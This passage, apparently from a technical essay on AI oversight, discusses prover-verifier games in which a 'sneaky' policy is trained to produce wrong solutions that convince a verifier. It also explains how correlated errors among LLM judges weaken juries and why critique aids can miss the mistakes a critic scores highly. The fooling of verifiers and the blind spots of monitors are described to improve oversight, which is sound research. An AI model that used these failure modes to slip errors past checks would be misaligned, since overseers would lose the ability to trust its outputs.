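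The game has its own stopping rule, which according to OpenAI ends training when the sneaky role can no longer produce wrong solutions that convince the verifier. Like a known-answer check, this rule tests for false positives, but it also uses an adversary to search for them. Because it tests only whether the verifier is fooled, a team would still have to check that people are equally hard to fool.

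For the helpful role, there is fairly good evidence that the benefit carries over to people. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful role's solutions more accurately over the rounds. By the end, they judged them as accurately as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written math. They became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky role's solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

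OpenAI reports that the method improved accuracy half as much as training on correctness alone. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the final accuracy at 60% for the method and 80% for training on correctness alone. A team that chose between the two policies by how well people could check their answers would therefore give up many correct answers.

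Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other rewrites its solutions so that a verifier can check them. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and 56.9% of the rewritten solutions were correct, whereas an ordinary prover-verifier game reached only 22.3%. They did not test the method with people, so it is unclear whether the rewritten solutions help raters find mistakes.

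Both methods require known answers for training. The verifier learns from correctness instead of preferences, so it depends less on human taste than CriticGPT does. Kirchner and colleagues also tried training the policy only to raise the verifier's score, as RLHF does with a reward model, and retrained the verifier in each round. The verifier generally became harder to exploit, but people's accuracy did not change significantly in a pilot test.

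The verifier's size also mattered. When it was as large as the policy, it didn't become more robust in later rounds, and people found the policy's solutions hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a policy can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though poor training settings could also explain the result.

### When the aid repeats the critic's error

Several checks are much better than one if they fail on different outputs. If each check passes a false claim half the time, five independent checks will all pass it only about 3% of the time, but five checks that fail on the same claims are no better than one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a person's questioning of a model as a series of such checks, and notes that an earlier version of its guarantees assumed independent rounds and an idealized verifier. Real people can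 misjudge a check even when someone has laid it out for them.

Language models' errors are far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors coincide within juries made up of a single model, where 0 means independence and 1 means that the judges always err together. On one benchmark, the correlation was at least 0.94 for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax models. By the standard formula, n judges with correlation ρ are worth

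n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.7, five judges are worth 1.3. Juries that mixed models from different families also did worse than independent errors would predict.

Even a different type of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a different type of judge. On 83 items that Jev got confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer 82 times. Errors in the benchmark's labels may account for some of these cases, but are unlikely to account for all of them. Mixing models helped more in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where discussion raised the accuracy of varied panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3% and slightly lowered the accuracy of single-model panels.

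An aid that catches many errors on average may miss the ones the critic scores high. Suppose a critique model catches 60% of the mistakes that the critic scores low, but only 20% of those that it scores high. Early in training, high-scoring mistakes might be 20% of the policy's mistakes, so the critique model would catch 52% overall. Training favors whatever the critic scores high, so that share might later rise to 80%, and the critique model would catch only 28%. It would look useful in a test before training but miss most mistakes when the team needed it to decide when to stop. A team can check for this weakness by sorting the wrong answers to its known tasks by the critic's score and measuring the catch rate separately for high and low scores.
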